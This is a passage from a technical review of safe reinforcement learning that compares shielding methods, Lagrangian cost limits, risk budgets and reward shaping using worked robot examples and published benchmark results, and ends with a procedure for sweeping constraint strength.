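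RECREG's shield is more permissive because it judges an action by whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe afterwards. An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates the risk under the agent's combined behaviour, in which the task policy is often still in control. Suppose a robot is about to enter a narrow corridor and its task policy tends to hit the far wall. Recovery RL may block the robot from entering, whereas RECREG allows it in as long as the backup policy could stop it in time.

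The backup policy also treats early and late violations alike. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so a policy might delay an accident instead of avoiding it. Goodall and Belardinelli apply no discount until the violation happens, so minimising the total cost is the same as minimising the probability of ever breaking the rule. The rule can concern the order of events, because both policies can receive the state of the automaton that tracks the rule.

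#### Dividing the risk between steps

The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability of a violation in an episode, and the program divides it among the steps. If 5% is acceptable over 100 steps, an equal division allows 0.05% per step. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of these shares, so it stays within 5% whatever the task policy proposes.

For a task with no fixed end, the shares can shrink. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

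$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

which adds up to ε over infinitely many steps. With ε = 5%, the first step may use about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. A robot that meets its only difficult junction on the hundredth step would have almost nothing left for it.

Keeping a running balance wastes less of the budget, but the program must subtract only the risk of the present step. Suppose the budget is 5% and the estimated total risk of an accident is 1%, of which 0.1% falls on the present step. If the program subtracts the full 1% at each step, it counts the same future danger repeatedly and uses up the budget in five steps. Subtracting only the 0.1% leaves about 4.9% if the agent survives the step.

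The theorem behind these budgets has a gap because it only requires the backup policy's starting risk to be below the whole budget, here 5%. Suppose that risk is 4%, all of it on the first step. The shield rejects the task policy's action because 4% exceeds that step's 0.05% share, and the backup policy takes the 4% risk instead. If the robot survives, the task policy may still add 0.05% on each of the other 99 steps, which brings the total risk to about 8.6%. The designer can close the gap by requiring the backup policy's starting risk to be within the first step's share.

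#### Three ways to estimate the risk

RECREG has three modes, which differ in what the program knows about the environment:

- **Exact.** The designer supplies the probability of every possible result of every action. The program calculates the backup policy and the risks before training, and the agent learns only about the reward.
- **Model-based.** The program counts what happened. If 85 of 100 forward moves ended one cell ahead, it estimates that probability as 0.85, then calculates the risk over the next H* steps from these estimates.
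- **Model-free.** The program keeps no model and learns the risk of each action directly. After each step it moves its estimate towards 1 if the agent broke the rule, and otherwise towards the estimated risk of the state that followed.

The two learning modes work only if the danger of any action that is too risky appears within H* steps, much as Thomas and colleagues assumed for their simulated runs. They also need data about every action in every state, including actions the shield is meant to block. For the grid of 400 cells and five actions, with H* = 10, an allowed error of 0.01 in the estimated risk, and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires hundreds of millions of visits to each of the 2,000 pairs of cell and action. Such formulas are very cautious. This one allows for a move to end in any of the 400 cells, although a real move can end in only five. But no formula of this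 kind provides much information about an action the agent has never tried.

Knowing the rule saves some trials. In one test, the automaton for the rule had 22 states. Because the automaton's transitions are known, the program can use one real robot step to update its estimates for all 22 states, as if the robot had made the same move at 22 different points in the sequence of events. Without this, the model-free mode learned more slowly and was less safe.

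#### Scoring rejected actions as zero

A shield that replaces actions can leave the task policy proposing the same dangerous action indefinitely, as with the water tank's valve. RECREG prevents this by setting the estimated return of every rejected action to zero. If no reward is negative, every permitted action has a return of at least zero, so a rejected action offers no advantage over a permitted one. The task policy learns this without the agent taking the rejected action.

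The score has the opposite effect when rewards are negative. Suppose the robot loses 1 for every step to its goal, and the best permitted route has a return of −20. Rejected actions scored at zero then look better than that route, so the task policy keeps proposing them and the backup policy stays in control. Goodall and Belardinelli's proofs exclude this case by requiring rewards of zero or more, although one of their test tasks, Media Streaming, has returns of about −21. When rewards are negative, a designer could score rejected actions below any return the agent could get.

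#### Results with known and learned dynamics

ProbShield, a 2025 method from the same research group, also assumes that the designer knows every probability. It lets the agent distribute the remaining risk over the possible next states. This preserves the best policy within the overall limit, but each action must include extra numbers, which makes learning harder. The table compares ProbShield with the three modes on the four tasks with complete results. Each entry shows the return, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

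| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −22.9 / 0.985 | −21.7 / 0.961 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 1.00 / 0.998 | 1.00 / 0.998 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 26.5 / 0.979 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.997 | 0.06 / 0.984 | 0.91 / 0.894 | 0.97 / 0.993 |

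The exact mode had a higher return than ProbShield on all four tasks and was safer on three. On Media Streaming it used more of the permitted risk, which may explain part of its advantage there. Its safety score of 0.951 on that task and ProbShield's 0.985 on Colour Bomb are below the requirement, but by no more than the margin of error.

In Mini Pacman, the method worked much better when the agent knew the probabilities in advance. With that knowledge, the agent collected nearly all the reward and broke the rule in 0.3% of episodes. The model-free agent broke it in 10.6%, about as often as PPO-Lagrangian, which had a higher return (0.98). The model-based agent broke it in 1.6% but collected almost no reward.

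Goodall and Belardinelli write that the learning modes met the required safety level "in almost all cases". On the averages in their tables, each mode met it on five of nine tasks, though some of the shortfalls are within the margin of error. The figures for the learning modes also cover only the last 100 episodes, so they exclude the harm done earlier in training.

#### Seaquest and Safety Gym

For games and robots with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains policies inside it. Before each action, the program simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps and counts how many break the rule. The rule is known, but the model must learn to recognise violations in its simulations by training on recorded steps with and without violations.

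The comparison includes DreamerV3 with no safety measure, DreamerV3 with a penalty that adjusts during training (an augmented Lagrangian), and AMBS, an earlier shield by the same researchers. Each entry gives the return and the violations per 1,000 steps, assuming the published rates are per step.

| Task | No safety measure | Adjusted penalty | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, three rules | 2,440 / 0.53 | 706 / 0.98 | 2,350 / 0.42 | 3,140 / 0.44 |
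| Seaquest, 30-step deadline | 2,440 / 1.79 | 580 / 0.19 | 2,480 / 0.20 | 2,700 / 0.25 |
| Point, Goal level 1 | 22.2 / 56 | 19.1 / 11 | 16.7 / 3.8 | 17.3 / 5.0 |
| Point, Goal level 2 | 20.6 / 188 | 12.7 / 34 | 6.4 / 13 | 7.9 / 21 |
| Car, Goal level 1 | 17.4 / 84 | 11.2 / 44 | 7.3 / 5.5 | 7.6 / 3.7 |

In Seaquest, the submarine with RECREG had the highest return under both sets of rules. One set requires it to surface only with a diver, never run out of oxygen and avoid enemies. A good player does most of this anyway, so the shield cut violations by only 16%. Under the other set, which adds a deadline for surfacing with a diver, it cut them by 86%.

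Safety and the task conflict more in Safety Gym. There RECREG cut violations by about 90% or more, but it lost 22% of the return on the easiest task and about 60% on the other two. Its results were hard to distinguish from those of AMBS. The adjusted penalty kept more of the return on every task but allowed more violations, and on Car it cut them by only about half.

These experiments have no useful safety guarantee. Each step was allowed a 1% risk, so the per-step limits add up to 10 over a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode, which is meaningless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Dividing a 5% risk budget equally among the steps would have allowed 0.005% per step. Counting failures in 512 simulations can't distinguish that risk from 0.1%, since there will often be no failures in either case.

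The printed rule for level 2 is also wrong. It forbids the robot to be in a hazard *and* touch a vase, so read literally it permits either on its own. Goodall and Belardinelli presumably meant "or".

### A shield that measures its own uncertainty

A learned model is most dangerous when it makes wrong predictions with high confidence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The margin is small near recorded data and grows in situations unfamiliar to the robot.

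The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller will keep the robot indefinitely. The robot must start inside this region. Before each action, the shield predicts the states the robot would pass through if it took the action and then switched to the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a rounded region that should contain the real state. The shield permits the action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safe area and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region.

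If the permitted risk is one in 100,000 per step, the ellipsoid has to reach about 4.3 standard deviations from the prediction. If the model predicts a distance of 0.5 metres from a wall with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the near edge of the ellipsoid is 0.07 metres from the wall and the check succeeds. With the same predicted distance but a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the edge is beyond the wall and the backup controller takes over.

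Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the ellipsoids with a formula instead of simulating many futures. Showing by simulation that a risk is below one in 100,000, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 runs without a failure before each action. The formula is fast because it treats the uncertainty as bell-shaped at every step, which is only approximately true.

At the end of training, the shielded agent broke no rules in any of ten tasks. Among the methods with perfect safety, it had the highest return or tied for it on seven tasks. Two of the other methods in that group were given the exact equations of motion. On a task with an awkwardly placed obstacle, the shielded agent's return was 22.9, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 34.2 by breaking the rule in every episode.

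The experiments also show two limitations. Early in training, before the model's margins were accurate, the agents committed some violations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the backup controller overrode the policy on every step. The shield kept the robot safe but prevented it from doing the task, so it earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forwards.

Hopper's dynamics may also have been partly known, because Goodall and Belardinelli designed its backup controller using a linear approximation taken from the simulator. An engineer with a real robot would need another source for that knowledge.

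### Limiting expected cost with a learned critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs neither a model nor a ready-made controller. Its shield limits an episode's expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, rather than the probability of a violation. A written rule can supply the cost signal, but the shield doesn't use the rule's formula to look ahead.

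The agent's state includes its remaining budget, and the agent chooses how much of that budget to assign to each possible action. A safety critic estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Without discounting, the probability of taking that action is

$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - q},$$

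where x is the remaining budget, t is the expected cost of the policy's own choices and q is the cost of the safest action. If x = 5, t = 8 and q = 2, the shield takes the safest action half the time, and the expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

Mixing lets the agent use its whole cost budget when a strict shield would not. The best policy within that budget may have to choose at random between a costly action and a safe one, as with the grid robot's quick and slow routes, but a strict shield would always block the costly one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their restriction still allows the best policy when each action always has the same result.

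The limit depends on the critic's accuracy. If the policy's choices in the example really cost 10 instead of 8, the expected cost is 6 and the agent exceeds its budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected cost that accounts for the critic's error, and report fewer cost violations on standard benchmarks, even early in training.

### Which guarantees hold from the first step

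All these methods come with a theorem, but most of the theorems say little about the period when the agent knows least.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the theorem limits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact; ProbShield | Probability of every result of every action | Probability of a violation | From the first step |
| RECREG, model-based | The rule and a look-ahead | Probability of a violation | After enough trials of every action in every state |
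| RECREG, model-free | The rule and a look-ahead | Probability of a violation | In the long run, with no stated date |
| SPICE | The unsafe area | Probability of a violation within the look-ahead | After the first round of data, while the model's error stays within its margin |
| Gaussian process shield | A backup controller and its safe region | Probability of a violation | Once the model's margins are accurate |
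| ProSh | A cost signal and a limit | Expected cost | From the first step, but loosely while the critic is inaccurate |

Only the methods in the top row offer a useful limit before the agent takes its first action, and they don't have to learn the dangers. ProSh's limit also holds from the start, but an untrained critic can be so inaccurate that the limit permits almost any cost. SPICE starts with a random policy and no shield because it doesn't yet have a model to check actions against.

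The theorems for RECREG's learning modes assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but the shield stops it from trying some of them. If a simulator is accurate enough, an engineer can resolve this conflict by collecting the data there without a shield and transferring the estimates to the robot.

A robot that has to learn in the real world must be given some safe behaviour to start with. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting SPICE with a deliberately cautious model and refining it as data arrives. The Gaussian process shield already has a suitable starting point because its backup controller is assumed to be safe before the robot has learned anything. A designer could let that controller run the robot until tests show that the model's margins are accurate. But the controller's steady driving reveals little about other actions, so the designer would have to add small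 variations and leave enough room for the robot to recover from them.

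## Setting how strongly the rule binds

Wherever a rule acts, the designer still has to decide how much return the agent may give up to obey it. Four common settings control this: a penalty weight, a Lagrange multiplier with a cost limit, a cost limit of zero, and a shield's risk threshold.

A small example shows how all four behave. A robot has two routes to its goal, and a step is unsafe if the written rule φ is false on it. The route through a hazard gives a return of 10 but includes 8 unsafe steps. The detour gives a return of 7 and has no unsafe steps.

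### A fixed penalty weight

With a penalty weight w, the agent maximises its return minus w for every unsafe step. The hazard route is then worth 10 − 8w and the detour 7, so the two are equal at w = 0.375. The best policy always goes through the hazard below that weight and always takes the detour above it. Raising w from 0 to 0.3, or from 0.4 to 40, therefore doesn't change the best policy.

The weight at which the choice flips depends on the scale of the reward. If a programmer doubles every reward, the routes return 20 and 14 and the choice flips at 0.75, so a weight of 0.5 is no longer enough. In a real task, the designer has to find the weight by trial and error. System III uses a weight of 1, which would be enough here, but its experiments don't test any others.

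A fixed weight can't reliably produce a compromise either. Suppose the designer accepts an average of 4 unsafe steps per episode. The best policy then takes each route half the time, for a return of 8.5. At a weight of exactly 0.375, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, so the weight doesn't favour an even split. At any other weight, the agent always prefers one route over the other.

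### A multiplier that follows the cost

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that training adjusts. After each round, the program compares the average cost per episode, C, with the limit d:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 4, the step size η is 0.05, the multiplier starts at 0, and the agent immediately switches to whichever route is worth more. The detour is always worth 7.

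| Round | Multiplier | Worth of hazard route | Route taken | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Hazard | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | Hazard | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 6.8 | Detour | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8.4 | Hazard | 0.4 |

From then on the multiplier alternates between 0.2 and 0.4, and the robot keeps returning to the hazard however long training lasts. Neither policy is the one the designer wanted, even though the average cost of 4 and average return of 8.5 over rounds 3 and 4 look perfect. The robot's final behaviour depends on whether training stops after an odd or an even round.

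A smaller step size doesn't stop the agent from switching routes. At 0.005, the agent goes through the hazard in the first 19 rounds instead of the first two. The multiplier then alternates between 0.36 and 0.38, and the agent changes route each time.

Real policies change more gradually, but the cause of the swings is similar. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to delay. The multiplier responds only after the policy's behaviour has changed, so the penalty is too weak for a while and then too strong. Stooke and colleagues designed their controller to dampen the swings, but Zhang and colleagues note that it adds settings to tune and often does no better than the ordinary update.

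Their own remedy adds a penalty on the square of the excess cost. Applied to a single multiplier, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$-J_r + \lambda\,(C - d) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(C - d)^2 ,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and ρ sets the strength of the new term. This term makes each further unsafe step more expensive than the last, so a mixture of routes can be better than either route alone. With λ = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the best policy goes through the hazard in 59% of episodes, for an average cost of 4.75. The program then adds ρ times the excess to the multiplier, which makes it 0.375. The best mixture is now exactly half and half, and it stays there. A real task won't settle this quickly, because training doesn't find the best mixture in every round.

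A high starting value for the multiplier can also reduce early harm. If it starts at 1 under the ordinary update with step size 0.05, the agent takes the detour for the first four rounds, until the multiplier falls to 0.2. This works only if the agent already has some idea which route is unsafe, and an untrained agent usually doesn't.

### A limit of zero

With a limit of zero, the first trip through the hazard raises the multiplier to 0.4. The agent then switches to the detour, and the multiplier stays at 0.4 because the cost is now zero.

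The multiplier can never fall, because the cost can't go below the limit. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that this makes Lagrangian methods very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. A low starting value can permit unsafe behaviour, and a high one can leave the agent permanently overcautious.

Suppose the robot occasionally drifts off the detour, which adds an average of 0.4 unsafe steps per episode. The multiplier then rises by 0.02 every round. After about 860 rounds it passes 17.5, and the penalty for taking the detour exceeds the return. A robot that stands still earns no return and takes no unsafe steps, so standing still becomes the best policy. With a limit of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, the multiplier would have started to fall as soon as the robot took the detour.

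### A shield's risk threshold

Adjusting a shield's threshold cannot produce a compromise between the two routes. The hazard route is certain to break the rule, so any threshold below 100% blocks it and leaves only the detour.

Thresholds matter when harm depends on chance, as on the slippery one-cell-wide bridge, where the risk is 6% per step and 27% over five steps. If the designer allows at most 1% per step, the shield blocks every move on the bridge. If the bridge is the only route, the robot obeys the rule but never reaches its target. Raising the threshold to 6% opens the bridge, but the robot then takes the full 27% risk. No threshold makes the crossing itself safer, which would require a wider bridge, a less slippery floor or a robot with better grip.

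Some shields apply the threshold to a longer period. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* can calculate the probability that the robot *ever* reaches an unsafe cell if it takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible. If no action meets the threshold, the tool allows the least risky one.

This measure has an odd effect on the bridge. If we assume that getting onto the bridge is safe and ignore slips along its length, the risks are as follows:

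- **Stepping onto the first cell** has a risk of 6%, because the robot could turn straight back.
- **Going on to the second cell** has a risk of 17%, from one move forwards and two back.
- **Going on to the third cell** has a risk of 22%, because the robot then needs three more moves to get off at either end.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk of a whole episode can exceed it. A threshold of 10% lets the robot onto the first cell and then forces it back, and the robot can repeat this any number of times, with a 6% risk each time. A threshold of 22% allows the whole crossing, which has a risk of 27%. Limiting the risk of a whole episode requires a risk budget, as in RECREG.

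### When a rule costs no return

*Planning for potential* (den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best policy under a rule can never earn more reward than the best policy without it, because the policies that obey the rule are a subset of all policies.

Whether a rule lowers the best possible return depends on what it forbids. In tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the best return falls only if the rule lengthens the shortest route, because the reward then arrives later and is discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rule that adds four steps lowers the best return by about 4%. The proof covers rules and goals that concern only the agent's actions, so it is a rough guide for a robot on a slippery floor, where the shortest route may not be the best.

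The theorem compares the best possible policies, which training often fails to find. A rule can therefore raise or lower the return an agent achieves, even if it leaves the best policy unchanged.

#### A rule that makes the task harder to learn

Den Hengst and colleagues tested an agent that recommends banking products to a simulated customer. The agent chooses among 38 actions, loses 1 point per turn and gains 20 if it provides the right information. The researchers worked with two experts to translate six requirements from a regulatory document into temporal logic. One requirement forbids the agent from making a recommendation until it knows the customer's objective.

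Without a shield, the agent reached 66% accuracy with a violation rate of 80%. Adding a shield eliminated the violations but reduced accuracy to zero. The rules require several actions in the right order before a recommendation. The agent explored by trying random actions, so it probably completed that sequence too rarely to learn from it.

The solution was to keep the shield and guide the agent towards the goal. A program works out how many steps remain in the automaton before a recommendation is possible, then gives each state a *potential*, Φ, that grows as this number falls. The agent receives

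$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) ,$$

where s is the present state, s′ the next one and γ the discount factor. The guided agent had no violations, and its accuracy was comparable to that of the agent without a shield. Its conversations averaged 10.0 turns instead of 7.7, which is probably the price of the required steps, although the margins of error overlap.

This extra reward does not change which policy is best. If the potential is zero or more, an agent gains nothing from it by staying in the same state, whereas System III's bonus rewards a robot for standing still. The strength of the guidance can also be set less carefully than a penalty weight. Raising it from 1 to 8 made the agent learn faster but did not significantly change its final performance.

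#### A rule that makes the task easier to learn

A shield helped the agent learn in the MiniGrid experiment from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to cross a slippery floor beside lava. It has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for slipping into the lava.

The experiment compared a threshold of 0.01, a threshold of 0.001, and no shield, with five runs of each. Agents with either threshold earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. Agents without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

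The thresholds keep the agent away from the lava. An agent two rows away has to slip twice in succession to fall in, which has a probability of roughly 0.1², or 0.01. An agent three rows away has to slip three times, with a probability of roughly 0.001. Making the threshold ten times stricter therefore requires about one more row of distance. This is a small loss on a wide floor, but a bridge one cell wide has no other row to use.

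Staying safe also helps the agent score, as in the games that Nikonova and colleagues chose, because falling into the lava lowers the reward. Someone who expects a rule to improve performance should first check whether breaking it ever raises the score. In the example with two routes, breaking the rule earns 3 more points, so no setting can make the agent follow it without losing those points.

### Turning expert rules into costs

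Both of those experiments use shields, but a designer can also give each written rule its own multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) does this with a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The robot receives seven lidar readings and the target's direction and distance, and it can move forward, turn left or turn right.

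Trained without rules, the robot often reached its target but wasted time on the way. The researchers wrote three rules against this:

- It must not turn back and forth on the spot.
- It must not turn more than 180 degrees in one direction.
- It must not turn when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

In *scenario-based programming*, each rule is a small program that runs alongside the others. It waits for certain events and declares which events it blocks. After a left turn, for example, the first rule blocks right turns until the robot moves forward.

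Here, unlike in a shield, the robot still carries out a "blocked" action, and the program adds 1 to the cost of the rule that blocked it. A rule's cost for an episode is therefore the number of times the robot broke it.

Such programs need testing as much as formulas do. In the printed code for the first rule, a left turn followed by a forbidden right turn leaves both directions blocked until the robot moves forward. A second right turn then counts as another violation, even though the robot is still turning the same way.

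#### Keeping the multipliers in check

Corsi and colleagues found that ordinary multipliers can grow so quickly that the agent learns to avoid violations and little else. They made three main changes:

1. All multipliers start at zero, and training begins to update them only once the robot has reached its target in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes.
2. They change at a tenth of the policy's learning rate.
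3. They can add up to at most one half. The reward gets the rest of the weight, so it always counts for at least as much as all the rules together.

The third change limits how strongly the rules can bind, because one violation can never cancel more than one unit of reward. That would be enough for the robot with two routes, which stops choosing the hazard route at a penalty of 0.375 per violation. But if the hazard route returned 16 instead of 10, the penalty would have to reach 1.125, so the robot would go through the hazard however often it broke the rule.

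The text describes one half as an upper bound on the sum of the multipliers, but the printed formula makes them add up to exactly one half whenever any of them is above zero. With a single rule, this would amount to a fixed penalty. The program presumably follows the text and rescales the multipliers only when their sum exceeds one half.

#### Results with the three rules

The average success rate rose from about 87% without rules to about 95% with them. The three kinds of wasteful behaviour occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode without rules and almost never with them. The paper reports that training without rules can also produce agents that succeed about 95% of the time, so the rules may make good runs more common without making the best runs better.

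A verification program then checked 60 networks of each type, all with success rates above 85%, on every possible input. It could not prove that any network trained without rules always obeyed even one rule. Of the networks trained with rules, it proved that 38 never turn back and forth and found violations in the other 22. It proved that 41 never turn too far and ran out of time on the other 19. It proved that 34 never turn when the path is clear, found violations in 9 and ran out of time on the other 17.

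The comparison with fixed penalties is less convincing. Corsi and colleagues used a penalty of 1.0 when comparing success rates and 0.05 when comparing violations. A heavy penalty is likely to reduce success and a light one to allow violations, so each comparison used the penalty likely to do worse on that measure. A penalty between the two might have done well on both.

These rules concern efficiency more than safety, since the ordinary reward already penalises collisions. They also start late, so they have no effect early in training. A delayed start would be a poor choice for a rule meant to prevent the first accidents.

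### Evidence from Safety Gym tasks

The banking, MiniGrid and wheeled-robot experiments all use symbolic rules. Three recent methods tested on Safety Gym tasks or their successors instead learn from the benchmark's cost signal. Their results are therefore evidence about how to set a constraint's strength, but not about whether writing one down helps.

#### SB-TRPO at a zero limit

Wagner and colleagues look for a way to train at a zero limit without making the agent useless. At each update, SB-TRPO works out the lowest expected cost it could reach in one step, c*, and requires only a fraction β of that improvement:

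$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J_c(\pi) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi) - c^*\big) .$$

If the current cost is 8, the lowest reachable cost is 6 and β is 0.75, the new policy's cost may be at most 6.5. The update raises the return as far as it can within that bound. The requirement applies at every update, so the cost keeps falling. An idealised version of the method reaches the lowest possible cost in problems with finitely many states and actions.

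Setting β to 1 gives CPO, which optimizes only for lower cost whenever the policy is over the limit. This can prevent an agent from learning a safe way to do the task. Suppose a hazard lies just behind a doorway and the robot could avoid it by turning left. Staying away from the doorway lowers the cost fastest, so a robot trained with CPO may learn to do that and never learn to make the turn.

The comparison used a zero limit for every method, 20 million training steps and five seeds. These are some of the results for the Point robot on level 2 of Goal:

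| Algorithm | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

SB-TRPO had a much higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian at about the same average cost. But none of the methods came close to zero cost on this task, so the limit was a training target that the robot did not meet. On easier tasks, such as keeping a simulated one-legged robot below a speed limit, SB-TRPO's cost was almost zero. Wagner and colleagues suggest that unsafe events are too rare and the gradient estimates too noisy for learning alone to remove the remaining violations. They recommend adding safeguards when the robot goes into use, and a shield with a written rule could serve as one.

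The other methods were also trained with a looser limit of 15. On the easier tasks, agents used the extra allowance and became less safe, but their return did not rise much. On the harder tasks, the return rose modestly and safety clearly worsened.

All these figures are for policies at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator, and they do not address safe exploration.

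#### SHAPO and harm during training

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost rate. Its method changes how training calculates an update, and a designer can add it to an existing algorithm. The method first shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that worsens performance most. It calculates the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters.

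As a result, the agent learns more from rare mistakes than from rare successes. Mani and colleagues derive this for a simple policy with bell-shaped action probabilities. For an action three standard deviations from the average, with the shift set to 0.1, their formula makes the update about 30% stronger if the action turned out badly and about 24% weaker if it turned out well.

SHAPO was tested on level 1 of Goal and Button with the Point robot, a cost limit of 10 and 10 million steps. Adding it to each algorithm improved return, cost rate or both. In one Lagrangian method, SHAPO also gave a better combination of return and cost at every starting value tested for the multiplier. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one setting, because a lucky choice of starting value can't explain the improvement.

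With SHAPO, the balance between safety and return still depends on the underlying algorithm and its settings. Like other methods that learn from the cost signal, SHAPO can't prevent the first accident.

#### A different multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives the rule the same weight in every state. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes an agent too cautious in safe places and too careless near hazards. Their method, SAC-ALaM, trains a network to set the multiplier for each state.

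Such a network can make the swings worse. Raising the multiplier near a hazard may also raise it in safe places nearby, and when the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network may forget that it is dangerous. Besides the squared penalty, Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a target for each state and train the network to match it:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(\lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s),\ 0\big) .$$

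Here F(s) is the expected future cost from state s, less a small tolerance in the experiments.

The method had the best overall balance of return and cost among the algorithms compared on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, and its training was steadier than an earlier multiplier network's. Its convergence proof is less reassuring because it assumes that networks can represent every function exactly and that return and cost vary with the policy in a simple, bowl-shaped way, assumptions that neural policies rarely satisfy.

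The learned multipliers could still help someone who writes rules. In the Goal task, they rise around obstacles as the robot speeds up, because it needs more room to brake. A rule about distance and speed would express roughly the same relationship. If the multiplier is high where the written rule φ is true, the rule may fail to cover a danger.

### How to sweep the strength and read the curve

A *sweep* trains the agent at several strengths and compares the results:

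1. **Choose one control and keep everything else fixed.** Include a run without the rule and one strict enough that the agent can barely do the task. Spread penalty weights and risk thresholds by factors of about three to ten, for example weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3.
2. **Train at least five seeds at each strength**, for the same number of steps. Five strengths then take 25 runs. Each run may cause accidents, so the sweep belongs in a simulator.
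3. **Record the final return, the final cost, the total cost during training and the share of episodes without a violation.** Count accidents separately from φ.
4. **Plot return against total cost during training**, with one point for each strength, and join the points in order of strength. Make a second plot with final cost.
5. **Set aside any strength that another one beats on both return and cost.**
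6. **Decide how much cost is acceptable, then choose the highest return within it.** Train that setting again with new seeds, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck.

The slope of the curve shows how much return the agent gives up for each unsafe step it avoids. For the robot with two routes, cost limits of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 allow best returns of 10, 9.25, 8.5, 7.75 and 7, so each unsafe step avoided lowers the best return by 0.375. This is also the penalty weight at which the robot's preferred route changes. A sweep of penalty weights would show only the two ends of this line, so a gap in the curve may come from using a penalty weight to control safety rather than from the task.

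Where the curve is flat, a stricter setting reduces harm without lowering the return, so there is little reason not to use it. If the return rises as the rule tightens, the rule is probably helping the agent learn, as the shield did in the lava example.

A sudden fall in return can mean that the rule has blocked the only route, as on the bridge, or that a permitted route remains but the agent can no longer find it, as in the banking task. Giving the agent extra guidance while keeping the rule at the same strength can help tell these apart. If the return recovers, the rule was not too strict. If it doesn't, the designer should check whether any permitted route exists before training for longer.

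The same plot gives a fairer comparison between two methods. If one has a higher return at every level of harm, the choice of strength can't explain its advantage. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much harm the designer will accept.
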